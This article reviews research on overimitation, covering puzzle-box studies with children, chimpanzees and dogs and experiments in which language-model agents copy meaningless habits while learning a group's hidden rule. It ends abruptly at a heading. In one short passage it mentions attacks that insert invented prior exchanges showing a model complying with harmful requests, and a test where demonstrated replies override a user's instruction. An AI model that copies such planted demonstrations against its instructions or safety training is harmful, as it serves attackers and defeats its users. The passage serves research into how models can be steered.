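# Overimitation in language models: copying demonstrated actions, and its use for steering and attack

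## What overimitation means and how it could be tested in a language model

Overimitation is the copying of demonstrated actions that do not help achieve the goal. The psychologists Lyons, Young and Keil introduced the word in 2007 to describe how young children who watch an adult open a puzzle box repeat the adult's useless actions along with the useful ones. AI researchers have since applied the term to language models. These models often receive worked examples in their input, and researchers ask whether the models also copy the parts that serve no purpose.

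In a typical study with children, *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014) tested 94 children aged five to eight. An adult unclipped the fastenings of a simple transparent box, tapped the top twice with her index finger, lifted the lid and took out a toy duck. The experimenter then handed the box to the child and asked for the duck "as quickly as you can". When the adult had demonstrated in person, the child also tapped the box in 70% of trials. Afterwards the children rated the actions on a five-point scale from sensible to silly. On average, they rated the tap 2.2 points sillier than a useful action on the same box, so most of them probably did not think the tap helped to open it.

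Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, built a counterpart for language models. They placed a newcomer among models that discuss exam questions and share their reasoning only with those who include a certain symbol in their messages. Individual members also had habits that had no effect on whether the others replied, such as writing the character Δ, the word "side" or the made-up word "velmish". The newcomer had to learn the rule from the group's conversations. After studying them, one model wrote down a rule that required all four markers and gave each useless one a function. According to this rule, Δ marked secondary points in lists, and "side" and "velmish" were tags on sentences or paragraphs.

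### Four conditions

Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, in *‘Over-imitation’*, reviewed 54 studies and define the behaviour as imitation of "perceivably causally unnecessary actions in relation to the goal" of a demonstrated sequence. With a requirement about measurement added, that gives four conditions:

1. Someone demonstrated the action to the learner.
2. The goal does not need it.
3. The learner could find out that the goal does not need it.
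4. Learners perform it more often after the demonstration than in a no-demonstration control, meaning a group or condition that faces the same task without having seen it done.

Overimitation requires a demonstration, but some critics object that "over" suggests children do more than they saw, when in fact they copy very precisely. Some prefer "indiscriminate imitation" or "blanket copying". Hoehl and colleagues keep "overimitation" because scores of studies already use it. They add that the term doesn't imply the habit is bad for children in everyday life.

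An action is unnecessary for a goal if a learner could leave it out and get the same result. Overimitation means copying such actions, so it excludes much copying that merely looks odd. For example, an infant who copies an adult by switching on an apparatus with their head is using an awkward method, but this isn't overimitation because the head movement switches the apparatus on.

The learner must be able to find out which actions matter, because copying everything is sensible for anyone who cannot see how a thing works. If the box is opaque, any of the adult's actions might release the toy, and Hoehl and colleagues count copying all of them as learning about the object. The line is hard to draw in practice. A bolt on the outside of a clear container cannot affect the reward inside, but a child who knows about remote controls might suspect that it does. Marsh and colleagues therefore chose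 boxes without any mechanism. For a language model, the text it reads must contain the information needed to distinguish useful actions from useless ones. If every message in the examples contained both the enforced symbol and a Δ, no reader could tell which one mattered, and repeating both would be reasonable.

The control group deals with actions that people perform anyway. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a transparent puzzle box as a public exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. Of 100 visitors who had seen someone open it with superfluous steps, 84 performed some or all of those steps. So did 18 of 121 visitors who had seen nobody open it. The effect of the demonstration is the difference between the two rates:

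P(action | demonstration) − P(action | no demonstration) = 0.84 − 0.15 = 0.69

Without the second group, one would have credited the demonstration with fiddling that visitors do of their own accord.

The same subtraction applies to models, but it matters more for some actions than others. Wynn and colleagues measure overimitation as the percentage of interactions in which the newcomer copies any unenforced habit. For "velmish" the baseline must be close to zero, since no model writes that word unprompted. But they drew the habits from the same list as their rules, and that list includes writing more than 400 words. A model may do that unasked, so a long answer after a long example is weak evidence of copying until the same model has been given the same question without the example. This control is easier to run on a model than on a child, because an experimenter can test the same model with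 and without the demonstration as often as needed, while a child who has seen the tap will remember it in later tests.

### Imitation and emulation

Psychologists distinguish imitation, in which the learner copies both the method and the result of a demonstration, from emulation, in which the learner reproduces only the result, by its own means (Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz, 2025, *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation*). A child who ignores the tapping and opens the box is emulating. A model is also emulating if it reads three sums worked out by a needlessly long method and solves the fourth correctly by a shorter one.

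The two words do not divide the experiments neatly. According to *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a review of work on apes and children, researchers studying overimitation usually record whether participants copied the irrelevant actions and pay little attention to how they copied them. A child might reproduce the exact movement of the adult's finger, or might only try to make the same contact with the lid. This distinction nearly disappears with a model that produces only text, because the text is both the action and its result. The answer can still be distinguished from the way the model reaches or presents it, and most tests with models rely on that distinction.

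### How a language model works, and why it copies

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time. A token is a word or piece of a word. The model computes a probability for each possible next token based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units act on one another. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a training algorithm runs large amounts of data through the network and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. For a text predictor, a mistake means giving a low probability to the token that came next. Most leading models are transformers, whose attention mechanism lets them draw on the most relevant parts of their input at each step.

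A model's context is all the text it reads before producing its next output. In a chat, this includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, any attached documents and the model's own earlier replies. Experimenters can write "earlier replies" that the model never produced and insert them into the context in the same form as real ones.

For a language model, a demonstration is an example of behaviour in its context. Someone who supplies "bread: pain, cheese: fromage, milk:" will get "lait" from any competent model, without mentioning French or translation. This is in-context learning, which Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, describe as the capacity to infer abstract patterns from examples in the input and apply them. Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context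 Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, point out that fine-tuning, or additional training on chosen examples, changes the model's weights, while in-context learning does not. Removing the examples from the context therefore also removes the behaviour they caused.

Training rewards a language model for copying, because a pattern that has held for five entries in an ordinary document usually holds for the sixth. If five example answers end in "velmish", the next is likely to end in "velmish" too, whatever the word is for. Transformers contain components, called induction heads, that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came after it. This copying doesn't require a social motive. Breslow and colleagues found in-context learning in models that predict DNA sequences, where there is no demonstrator to please or custom to join. Their finding is a reason to be cautious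 about explaining a model's copying in the terms psychologists use for children.

A pure text predictor makes a poor assistant, since it may continue a question with further questions. In post-training, developers therefore train it on sample conversations in which an assistant answers well, then adjust it to favour the replies that human or automated judges prefer. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, describe the aim as turning a flexible pattern completer into a helpful assistant that stays the same whatever the context. The finished assistant follows instructions, but it still predicts its answers one token at a time, and its older tendency to continue a pattern can conflict with its newer tendency to do as the user asks.

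Many models now also work as agents, which act over several steps by calling tools or running code. The model writes a command, other software executes it and adds the outcome to the context, and the model reads the outcome before writing the next command. Claude Code, which works on software, and ChatGPT Agent are well-known examples. Agents are of interest for studying copying because their commands are separate from the resulting state of the files or web pages, so the means can be distinguished from the result, as with a box and a duck. An agent's context also fills up with records of past actions, its own or those of other agents, which can work as demonstrations even though nobody chose them for that purpose.

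### Four kinds of copying

Experiments on models have tested several kinds of copying, which differ in what is wrong with the copied behaviour. In pointless copying, as with Δ and "velmish", the action achieves nothing and does no harm beyond wasting a few words.

Mistaken copying is when a model repeats an answer or procedure that does not fit the current case. Han et al. (2024), in *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning*, tested an early version of this error, modelled on infants who keep reaching for a toy where they found it before, even though they have just watched someone hide it elsewhere. The more examples of one answer pattern the models had been given before the pattern changed, the worse they performed afterwards. Models trained on extensive, high-quality data were less susceptible.

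In instruction-breaking copying, the examples contradict an explicit instruction. Camassa and Shiller had a user tell the model to answer every question with "USA", inserted a series of earlier replies that all read "EU", and then asked one more question. In harmful copying, the examples show behaviour that the developers trained the model to avoid. Camassa and Shiller mention attacks that use invented exchanges in which the model has already complied with harmful requests.

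In the strict sense, overimitation is copying an action that makes no difference to the result. A child who skips the tap still gets the duck, so copying the tap is overimitation. Copying a wrong answer doesn't qualify, because it makes the model do worse. Replying "EU" doesn't qualify either, because it defeats the only goal the user set. A harmful answer may be exactly what the person asking wants, so it isn't pointless, though it is objectionable for other reasons.

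The other three kinds of copying are also relevant, because pointless copying alone is weak evidence of how strongly demonstrations affect a model. Little discourages a model from writing "velmish", so even one with a slight tendency to copy might do it every time. When copying conflicts with a correct answer, a clear instruction or safety training, the number of examples needed before the model copies gives some measure of the tendency. One hypothesis is that all four kinds occur because the model continues patterns in its context. But a model that freely copies meaningless markers could still be hard to lead into harmful behaviour.

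### Who decides what is irrelevant

Physics determines which actions open a box, but no comparable rule determines which features of an example a user wants repeated. Suppose a shopkeeper gives a model three product descriptions, each forty words long with the price on the last line, and asks for a fourth. Neither the length nor the position of the price is needed to describe the product, but a model that ignored them would have misunderstood the request, because examples are a normal way to show what one wants. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) treats demonstrations and written instructions as two ways of presenting the same task, and compares the internal representations that each produces. Much of what looks like overimitation in a text task may therefore be the model correctly doing what the user wants.

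Research on children has a milder form of this problem. Hoehl and colleagues note that when a child in a study room watches an adult perform an obviously useless action, the child may conclude that the adult expects more than just the result. Children could therefore copy more in such studies than in everyday life, although the zoo visitors, who did not know they were in an experiment, also copied.

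In a text task, then, the experimenter has to establish what is irrelevant in a way that the model could detect. Wynn and colleagues did this by having the other models withhold their reasoning from a newcomer that left out the symbol, but never penalise anyone for leaving out the Δ. In another version, the newcomer was told it had a limit of 200 words, and the useless habits demonstrated to it included writing a sonnet before answering. Copying the sonnet would use up some of those words, so it is hard to argue that the task calls for it.

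Even in a careful design, an action is irrelevant only to the goal the experimenter has in mind. Rizvanović and colleagues describe a view that children sometimes treat reproducing the adult's method as the more important goal, in which case the tap is relevant to what the child is trying to do. The same doubt applies to a model that has learned in training that people who provide examples usually want more of the same. A high rate of copying can't resolve this doubt. Changes in the rate are more informative, for instance whether copying falls when the instructions state the goal outright, when the action takes much more effort, or when the context shows others succeeding without it.

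## Children, apes and dogs at the puzzle box

Research on overimitation grew out of a comparison between chimpanzees and children. Horner and Whiten tested whether learners who can see how a box works will skip the steps that do nothing (*Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, 2005).

The experiment used two boxes, identical except that one had clear walls and the other opaque ones. A bolt covered a hole in the top, and a small door covered a hole in the front. The front hole led down a tube to a piece of food, but a barrier inside the box blocked the way from the top hole. The demonstrator hit the bolt, removed it and pushed a metal rod through the top hole until it struck the barrier. The demonstrator then opened the door, pushed the rod into the front hole and drew out the food. Anyone watching the clear box could see that the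 actions at the top did not help to reach the food.

Twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda took part. Each watched three demonstrations before its first attempt and one more before each of two further attempts, and later repeated the procedure with the other box. Sixteen Scottish nursery children aged three and four went through almost the same procedure, with a sticker in place of the food. Horner and Whiten counted how many of all rod insertions went into the useless top hole. The medians were:

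| Group | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees largely stopped using the top hole once they could see the barrier. Those that began with the clear box kept ignoring the hole when the walls were opaque, so they had probably remembered what they learned. In two further tests, the same animals had to choose between rakes, only one of which could reach food. They chose correctly in 80% of trials when the choice depended on whether the rake touched the food, and in 75% when it depended on whether a transparent barrier was in the way. Chance was 50% in both tests.

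Some researchers doubt that the chimpanzees were imitating even with the opaque box. Poking sticks into holes comes naturally to them, so they may have learned only where to poke. This objection doesn't affect the result with the clear box, where the chimpanzees skipped a step they could see was useless.

The children used the top hole just as much when they could see the barrier as when they couldn't. In a pilot study, children had said the game was about copying and were eager to show how well they could do it. To discourage this in the main study, Horner and Whiten had the experimenter tell each child to do whatever they thought necessary and leave the room, and they filmed the child with a hidden camera. The study had no group of children who saw no demonstration. But the visitors to Edinburgh Zoo were later given a box of the same design, and few of those who had seen nobody open it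 used the top hole.

### Training children to leave steps out

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tried to stop children from copying useless steps. They reasoned that training and instructions against this should work if children copy to please an adult or out of habit, but fail if the demonstration changes what children believe about the object.

The training used eight familiar containers. For example, the experimenter tapped a plastic jar with a feather, unscrewed the lid and took out a toy dinosaur. He then asked the child which of these actions had been necessary, praised correct answers and corrected wrong ones. Right after this training, 63 children aged three to five watched him open unfamiliar, largely transparent puzzle objects, again adding useless steps. He then told each child to get the toy out "however you want" and left the room. A control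 group of 62 children had the same training but did not see him open the puzzle objects.

The trained children still copied the useless steps. Lyons and colleagues report the effect as an odds ratio, which is the odds that a child performs the useless step after a demonstration divided by the odds without one. The ratio was 147 for one object, 22 for another and 5 for a third. Children who did best in training copied as often as the rest.

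The experimenter then said that the study was over. He pretended to be in a hurry and asked each child to check whether the toys were back inside the objects for the next participant. Copying did not fall significantly on two of the three objects. On the third it fell but was still four times as common as in the control group.

In another experiment, the experimenter warned 29 new children that he might do something "silly and extra", and told them firmly to leave it out. They copied about as often as children who had received no warning. This result is weaker than the others because each child saw only one of two objects, so each comparison included only about fifteen warned children, too few to detect a moderate drop in copying.

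Lyons and colleagues explain the results by automatic causal encoding. In their account, a child who watches an adult deliberately handle an unfamiliar object automatically records every purposeful action as part of how the object works. This is usually a good way to learn, since most of what adults do with tools has a function and the mechanism is often hidden. But when some of the actions are useless, the child still comes to believe they are necessary, and so cannot leave them out even when asked to.

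Two other findings support this account. On one puzzle object, the adult used an awkwardly placed handle to turn a basket, although turning it was useless. Of the children who copied the turn, 78% found an easier way to do it, so they were trying to be efficient even though they kept the useless step.

The other finding came from an object in two halves. The adult performed a useless action on one half and opened the other. Children copied the useless action when a connector joined the halves, but when a gap separated the halves, they performed it no more often than a control group. A child who copies to be sociable has the same reason to copy in both cases, but the action could conceivably have a mechanical effect on the other half only when the two are connected.

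### Adults, and people who do not know they are in a study

Adults also copy useless steps. In the zoo study, Whiten and colleagues had a researcher pose as a visitor, open the box within sight of a real visitor, laugh at the note inside and move on. Children and adults did not differ significantly in how much they copied. Assignment to groups was not strictly random, because visitors who reached the box before the demonstration began went into the control group, but this probably doesn't explain a gap as wide as 84% against 15%.

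Adults copy fewer useless actions when they have also seen a shorter method. McGuigan, Gladstone and Cook (2012), in *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, showed 84 adults two people opening a puzzle box. Participants copied an average of 3.7 of five useless actions when both demonstrators included them, but 1.0 when only one did. Whether the demonstrators stayed in the room made no significant difference.

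McGuigan and colleagues then showed 31 students three demonstrations with the useless actions and one without. Copying rose again, to an average of 3.2 useless actions when four different people gave the demonstrations and 2.4 when two people did. An experimenter then asked the same students to check whether a second box, supposedly for the next participant, contained its reward. While checking, students in the four-person group performed an average of 0.5 useless actions, and those in the two-person group 0.1.

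This near-disappearance of overimitation seems to conflict with the zoo study, where adults copied without knowing they were being tested. One likely reason is that the students had already seen someone open the box the short way and had opened one themselves, while the zoo visitors had seen only the long way. If so, knowing a shorter method affects copying more than knowing that one is being tested. But the students had also just heard a plain practical request, which may have made clear that nobody cared about the method.

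### When the demonstrators disagree

In *Selective copying of the majority suggests children are broadly ‘optimal-’ rather than ‘over-’ imitators*, Evans, Laland and colleagues varied how many people performed a useless step. They tested 252 children aged four to six at British science centres. Most watched a video of four women taking a sticker capsule out of a transparent box. Depending on the condition, four, three, one or none of the women first performed the useless step, sliding a door open and closed twice. A control group saw no video.

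| Women who performed the useless step | Children who performed it on their first attempt | Difference from the control group |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 86% | +70 points |
| 3 of 4 | 41% | +25 points |
| 1 of 4 | 14% | −2 points |
| No video (control group) | 16% | |

When the women disagreed, the lone dissenter showed her method three times and each of the others showed theirs once. The children saw both methods equally often, so only the number of people using each differed.

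Children copied the useless step half as often when one of the four women left it out. They did follow the majority when none of the women performed the useless step and the women disagreed only about which of two equally good methods to use, with 76% choosing the more common method. Children also dropped the useless step sooner than the useful action as they practiced. Of those who had seen all four women perform the useless step, 70% included it in each of their three attempts, while 92% kept to the useful action they had seen.

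Evans and colleagues count these results against automatic causal encoding. Children copied more when three women slid the door than when one did. If children copied only because they mistakenly believed the step was necessary, seeing one woman get the sticker without it should make them stop, however many others performed it. This is a good argument against mistaken belief as the only cause, though children who are unsure how a box works might also reasonably treat three people as better evidence than one.

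### Why people copy useless steps

The 2019 review by Hoehl and colleagues groups explanations of overimitation by whether the copier might be trying to operate the object, get on with the demonstrator, or follow a rule.

One explanation is that children mistakenly believe the useless actions help. Besides the work by Lyons and colleagues, the review cites evidence that children do not copy useless actions that look accidental. When children are alone, they also copy actions on the container more readily than clapping or tapping a tool on the hand, which could hardly affect a reward inside it. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* reports that children copy more after a tool has proved useful and after they have failed at a task, which makes sense if they are unsure what works.

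Much of the evidence suggests that children copy useless actions without believing that they help. Kenward, Karlsson and Persson (2011) asked five-year-olds why they intended to perform a useless action. According to Marsh and colleagues, only 10% gave a causal reason and the rest could not justify it, although children may have beliefs that they cannot put into words. In their own study, Marsh and colleagues found that children were more likely to copy actions they rated silly than actions they rated sensible. Hoehl and colleagues describe experiments in which children also copied useless actions that the demonstrator performed after reaching the goal. It is hard to see how these children could have believed that the actions helped.

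Children may copy because they want to be like the demonstrator or to be liked. In Nielsen and Blank (2011), children saw one adult open a box with useless actions and another open it without them. One of the adults then left, and the children copied the one who stayed. McGuigan and colleagues found no such effect in a version for adults. Marsh and colleagues found that older children copied more from a live demonstrator than from a video, which fits a social motive. But these children also copied more when the demonstrator had not made eye contact, which fits it less well.

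Studies of autistic children bear on this explanation because autism often affects social motivation. Some found that autistic children copied fewer useless actions than non-autistic children, while others found no difference. The review attributes part of the disagreement to differences in the children and the tasks.

The wish to affiliate cannot explain all overimitation, since the zoo visitors copied a stranger who had paid them no attention and walked away. It also doesn't obviously explain why children often object when somebody else leaves out the useless step.

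On the norm-learning account, which Kenward and colleagues proposed in 2011, children take the demonstration as showing how one ought to do the task. The main evidence comes from later studies in which children criticised a puppet for skipping the useless action and called its behaviour incorrect, sometimes even when the puppet had achieved the goal.

Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy describe a typical demonstration as a useless action A, a useful action B and an effect E. If the child thinks the point is to bring about E, they can skip A and use any method that works. If the child thinks the activity consists of doing A, then B, then getting E, anyone who leaves out A has done it wrong. Context affects which interpretation the child adopts. For instance, children copy more when the adult presents the sequence as a conventional activity than when the adult presents it as a way to get a result.

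Keupp and colleagues (2016) tested how children respond when copying does damage. In some conditions, the useless action led to the loss of a valuable item belonging to the experimenter. They used both the conventional and the practical introduction. When nothing was lost, children copied more after the conventional introduction. When the experimenter lost the item, children copied less after either introduction. The loss also changed how they reacted to a puppet that performed or omitted the action.

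This shows that children weigh a demonstrated step against other considerations, which neither automatic encoding nor a simple habit of copying would predict. But the loss fell on someone else, so the experiment is evidence that children avoid causing harm, not that they save themselves trouble. Children seem more willing to accept a loss of their own. In a 2011 study by Lyons and colleagues, children raced an orangutan puppet to retrieve a reward and repeatedly lost because they kept to the inefficient method. Hoehl and colleagues suggest that the children may have thought the useless steps were rules of the game and that they were playing fair by following them.

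In 2020, Schleihauf and Hoehl proposed a dual-process account of overimitation, which distinguishes quick, automatic responses from slower, deliberate ones. On this account, a child at the puzzle box may copy everything by default, without considering what each step does, or may recognise that a step is useless and decide to perform it for a social reason.

Some of the best evidence for such a mixture comes from experiments that change what children learn first. In experiments by Schleihauf and colleagues (2018), five-year-olds who first saw the efficient method performed no useless actions. When a second adult then demonstrated useless actions, the children as a group performed them no more often than children who had seen no demonstration. Wood, Kendal and Flynn (2013) likewise found that children who had explored a box for themselves were less likely to adopt useless steps later.

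Children sometimes keep copying a long method even after they have seen a shorter one. Hoehl and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which five-year-olds learned a long method from a friendly adult and then saw a second adult use a short one. The children switched to the short method if the second adult had spoken to them and made eye contact, but they kept the useless steps if that adult had ignored them, even though they were alone and free to do as they liked.

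Hoehl and colleagues conclude that copying depends on how much the situation directs a child towards learning an efficient method and how strongly the child feels expected to comply. Children under strong social pressure copy even steps that cannot affect the reward, but they mostly leave such steps out when there is little pressure and a clear practical aim. This account explains more of the results than any single motive does, but it is harder to refute because researchers can often attribute an unexpected result to unmeasured pressure. The experiments above do not isolate an automatic process either. That would require comparing, for example, children who had to act at once with children who had time to think.

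### Age and culture

On most puzzle boxes, children copy more useless steps as they get older. According to the review by Hoehl and colleagues, children of 23 months copy almost none of the useless actions on a clear box like Horner and Whiten's. Copying then rises steeply before school age and more slowly afterwards, until adults copy nearly everything. Speidel, Zimmermann, Green and colleagues (2021) also found more overimitation in older preschoolers than in younger ones, and attribute part of the increase to the growth of basic cognitive abilities, which children need in order to take in a long sequence and copy all of it.

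The trend reverses in some tasks. When researchers added useless actions to a familiar routine such as making a sandwich, five-year-olds copied fewer of them than three-year-olds. In the study by Evans and colleagues, older children copied less than younger ones when the four women disagreed, but not when they were unanimous. Both results suggest that older children are better at leaving out a useless step when they have independent evidence of how the task works.

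Most of this research involves Western children. Studies in southern Africa, Australia, Japan and Vanuatu have also found overimitation, but the non-Western groups in earlier studies had long been in close contact with Western cultures, as Berl and Hewlett (2015) note in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*. They therefore tested the Aka, hunter-gatherers in the Congo Basin, and their farming neighbours, the Ngandu. Aka children aged four to seven copied almost no useless actions, and significantly fewer than Ngandu children of the same age. Aka adults copied about as much as Western adults. Overimitation therefore does not appear in early childhood in every culture, and upbringing may affect when it develops.

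Comparisons across studies require some caution because researchers run and score the tasks differently. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation*, note that a child who taps a box once often gets the same score as one who taps it five times. Studies also differ in how long the experimenter plays with the child beforehand and how the experimenter responds to the child's questions, and many reports omit these details. Among recent studies that replaced the unfamiliar experimenter with a parent, teacher, puppet or robot, some found that children copied familiar people more, while others found that they copied strangers or non-human demonstrators more.

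These differences may explain why researchers disagree about whether children keep copying once they believe a study is over. Lyons and colleagues found that they mostly did, but McGuigan and Robertson (2015) found that children of a similar age switched to the efficient method.

### Other apes, and dogs

No experiment has yet shown great apes copying actions they could see were useless. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* disputes several supposed differences between humans and other apes, but accepts that this difference has held up so far. Later studies with orangutans and bonobos match Horner and Whiten's result for chimpanzees.

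The comparison is not quite even, because the children watched a member of their own species and Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees watched a human. If overimitation depends on wanting to resemble the demonstrator, or on recognising the customs of one's own group, an ape has less reason to copy a human than a child does. So the results show that apes don't copy useless steps from people the way children do, but they are weaker evidence about what an ape would learn from its mother.

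Dogs, by contrast, copy useless actions from people. Ludwig Huber and colleagues in Vienna had pet dogs watch their caregiver touch coloured dots on a wall and then slide open a door with food behind it. Touching the dots had no effect on the door, but many dogs touched them too. They copied an unfamiliar experimenter less often. In later work by the same group, dogs copied their caregiver even when they already had experience with the task.

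The dogs' behaviour fits the affiliation account better than automatic causal encoding, because a mistaken belief about the door would not explain why it mattered who gave the demonstration. A simpler possibility is that pet dogs have learned to follow their caregiver's lead because doing what the caregiver wants usually gets them food and praise.

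## Agents that copy a community's meaningless habits along with its rule

Communities sometimes insist on actions that do nothing for the task. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. The men use only dark feathers, smoke them over a grill and keep the finished arrows warm, although ethnographers think much of this does not improve the arrows. On nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine. One man makes longer arrows with brightly coloured feathers, and the others mock him. An AI system that learned arrow-making from the Awá and kept only the useful steps would make working arrows but break the community's rules.

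Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule silly if following it brings nobody else a direct material benefit, as with a dress code. An important rule, such as a speed limit, directly affects other people's welfare. Silly rules can mean a great deal to the people who follow them, and they may help a group survive. In simulations, members stayed in a group only while they expected enough others to punish breaches of the important rules, and silly rules gave them more chances to see who would punish. After a false alarm shook members' confidence, about three-quarters of the groups in which 90% of interactions concerned silly rules survived for 250 time steps, with half their members left on average. Surviving groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. Silly rules helped only if enforcing them was a small burden, and they were purely a burden when members already knew how many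 others would punish.

A newcomer to such a group therefore can't decide what to copy just by working out which actions are useful. It needs what Gillian Hadfield and colleagues call normative competence. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as detecting social sanctions, attributing them to the behaviour that caused them, and adjusting one's own behaviour to fit. An agent can notice a sanction and still fail at attribution. For example, it may see that the group is ignoring it but be wrong about which action it left out.

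### The community debate

Wynn and colleagues study this problem using MMLU-Pro, a collection of hard multiple-choice exam questions. The newcomer is Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, and the community is two copies of GPT-5 nano, another small model. The agents first answer each question separately, then revise their answers over three rounds of discussion.

The two members always share their reasoning with each other. If the newcomer's latest message breaks the norm, they reply "No response." without explaining why. Access to their reasoning makes the newcomer more accurate, so it benefits from learning the norm. It only watches at first, then takes part more and more often over 50 questions.

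Wynn and colleagues adapted 38 of the 48 possible norms from a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as including a check mark, beginning with "Great question!" or using the word "true" exactly twice. The other ten involve made-up words. One requires messages to begin and end with "snondle", and another replaces "and" with "drendal". The norms are arbitrary so that a model cannot follow them from what it learned in training.

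In the simplest version, the newcomer's context contained a record of its last ten debates. This memory-only agent rarely followed the norm, even when it ran on Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model. Its accuracy on the exam questions stayed below 30%, much lower than in a control where the members always shared their reasoning.

Wynn and colleagues then added a component that rewrites the newcomer's draft before the members see it. They tried four designs, each with several language models doing the rewriting:

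| Component | What the model reads | What its prompt tells it to do |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Conversations between members | Edit the draft to match the patterns in the conversations |
| Infer + Edit | Conversations between members | Summarise the criteria that members must follow, then edit the draft to satisfy them |
| Contrastive | Members' conversations and the newcomer's rejected messages | Find the minimal rule that explains the difference, then edit the draft to follow it |
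| Theory of Mind | Members' messages and the newcomer's messages | Find the minimal rule, estimate what each member believes the rule to be, revise the rule, then edit the draft |

All four designs did better than memory alone, and Wynn and colleagues conclude that a model needs a separate mechanism for learning norms. But the prompts also differed. The memory-only agent's prompt told it to find "constructive ways to re-establish dialogue" if others would not engage, but didn't mention a hidden rule. Three of the designs had prompts that mentioned one, and Direct Edit was instructed to match the members' messages. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from these hints. Giving the memory-only agent the same hints would show how much.

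### Learning one rule at a time

Before adding any distracting habits, Wynn and colleagues measured how often the newcomer's messages obeyed a single norm. Direct Edit did best, averaging 61%. Infer + Edit's results depended heavily on the model that did the rewriting. It reached 63% with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model tested in the components, but only 12% with GPT-5 nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B.

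Norms that required one small insertion, such as a symbol or a fixed phrase, were the easiest, at 61% on average. Replacing a common word with a made-up one throughout a message averaged 30%, and using a word an exact number of times averaged 17%. Some differences had little to do with difficulty. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B began its messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when that was the norm, but with "zorbax" only 2% of the time, although the two rules differ only in the word. Wynn and colleagues suggest that how a model splits words into tokens and which examples it happened to see may matter.

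These figures are rough. Wynn and colleagues report an average of 79% for the check mark in their analysis but 55% in their table of individual norms, and they do not explain the difference.

### Adding one member's habits

To test for overimitation, Wynn and colleagues gave individual members habits, such as using the symbol Δ, from the same list of behaviours as the community's rule. Neither the Δ nor the symbol required by the rule helps a newcomer answer an exam question. Only copying the Δ counts as overimitation, because using the required symbol gets the newcomer a reply.

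Systems that followed the norm better also copied the habits more often. Many systems copied at least one habit more often than they followed the norm. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind designs, which direct the model's attention to differences between accepted and rejected messages, copied the habits somewhat less than the other two designs.

The systems also put habits in their written rules, so careless editing was not the only problem. In one case, the norm was to include a light bulb, while the star and the word "side" were only habits. Infer + Edit wrote that agents "are expected to include specific symbols, such as the lightbulb and star", and that they often use "side" to structure their reasoning. In another case, the norm was to include a star, but Contrastive produced a rule that required "velmish" and did not mention the star. Systems that described the true norm more accurately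 did not copy the habits any less, because their descriptions often included the habits too.

Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models imitate behaviour without working out whether the community enforces it. The written rules support this conclusion, but the rates of copying are harder to interpret.

A system that readily adds things to the newcomer's draft will add more of both the norm and the habits than one that seldom changes it. Norm-following and overimitation would therefore rise together to some extent even if every system were equally good at telling the norm from the habits.

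The measure of overimitation also counts a message if it contains any of the habits, which makes the rate rise with the number of habits. Suppose a system includes the required symbol in 60% of its messages and each of three habits in 30%, independently of one another. The share of messages with at least one habit is then:

1 − (1 − 0.3)³ = 0.66

This system is twice as likely to include the norm as any one habit, yet its overimitation rate is higher than its norm-following rate. Separate rates for each habit would show whether the real systems also favoured the norm over each one.

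Wynn and colleagues also don't report how often models show the habits without a demonstration, which matters for common behaviours. The norm with the highest average in their table, at 66%, was to write at least three paragraphs, which a model might do unprompted.

*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) shows how large such default tendencies can be. It placed models in simulated group chats with hidden norms, some of them in opposing pairs. Across six models, compliance was 99% when the group expected informal address but 64% when it expected formal address. With only the informal groups, the models would have looked almost perfect at learning the norm.

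### What the prompts ask for

Some of the copying also followed the prompts' instructions. In Direct Edit, the model has to make the draft "consistent with the communication patterns observed in the transcripts". If a member regularly writes Δ, that is one of the patterns, so a model that adds it is doing as instructed. Direct Edit is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can distinguish a norm from a habit.

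Infer + Edit is a better test because its prompt asks for the criteria that members must follow and explains that members give unhelpful replies to anyone who doesn't follow them. But the model sees only successful conversations between members. It can rule out a habit if a member omits it in one of these conversations, but it has no rejected messages for comparison.

The fairest tests are Contrastive and Theory of Mind, which prompt the model to find the smallest rule that explains the evidence, but both have complications. Contrastive's editing prompt requires "plain text with no special characters", although many of the norms and some of the habits are symbols or emojis. This may have suppressed some copying, and may also help explain why Contrastive never followed some of the norms. In Theory of Mind, the model has to estimate what each member believes, but the messages it receives aren't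 clearly labelled by author, which makes it harder to recognise a habit as belonging to one member.

Despite these problems, the copying in these two designs is good evidence of overimitation. Both prompts include an instruction to write a minimal rule, but the models still wrote rules containing markers that the community did not enforce. The Theory of Mind prompt also includes an instruction to look for features present in every member's message, which should exclude a habit that only one member has.

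### A limit of 200 words

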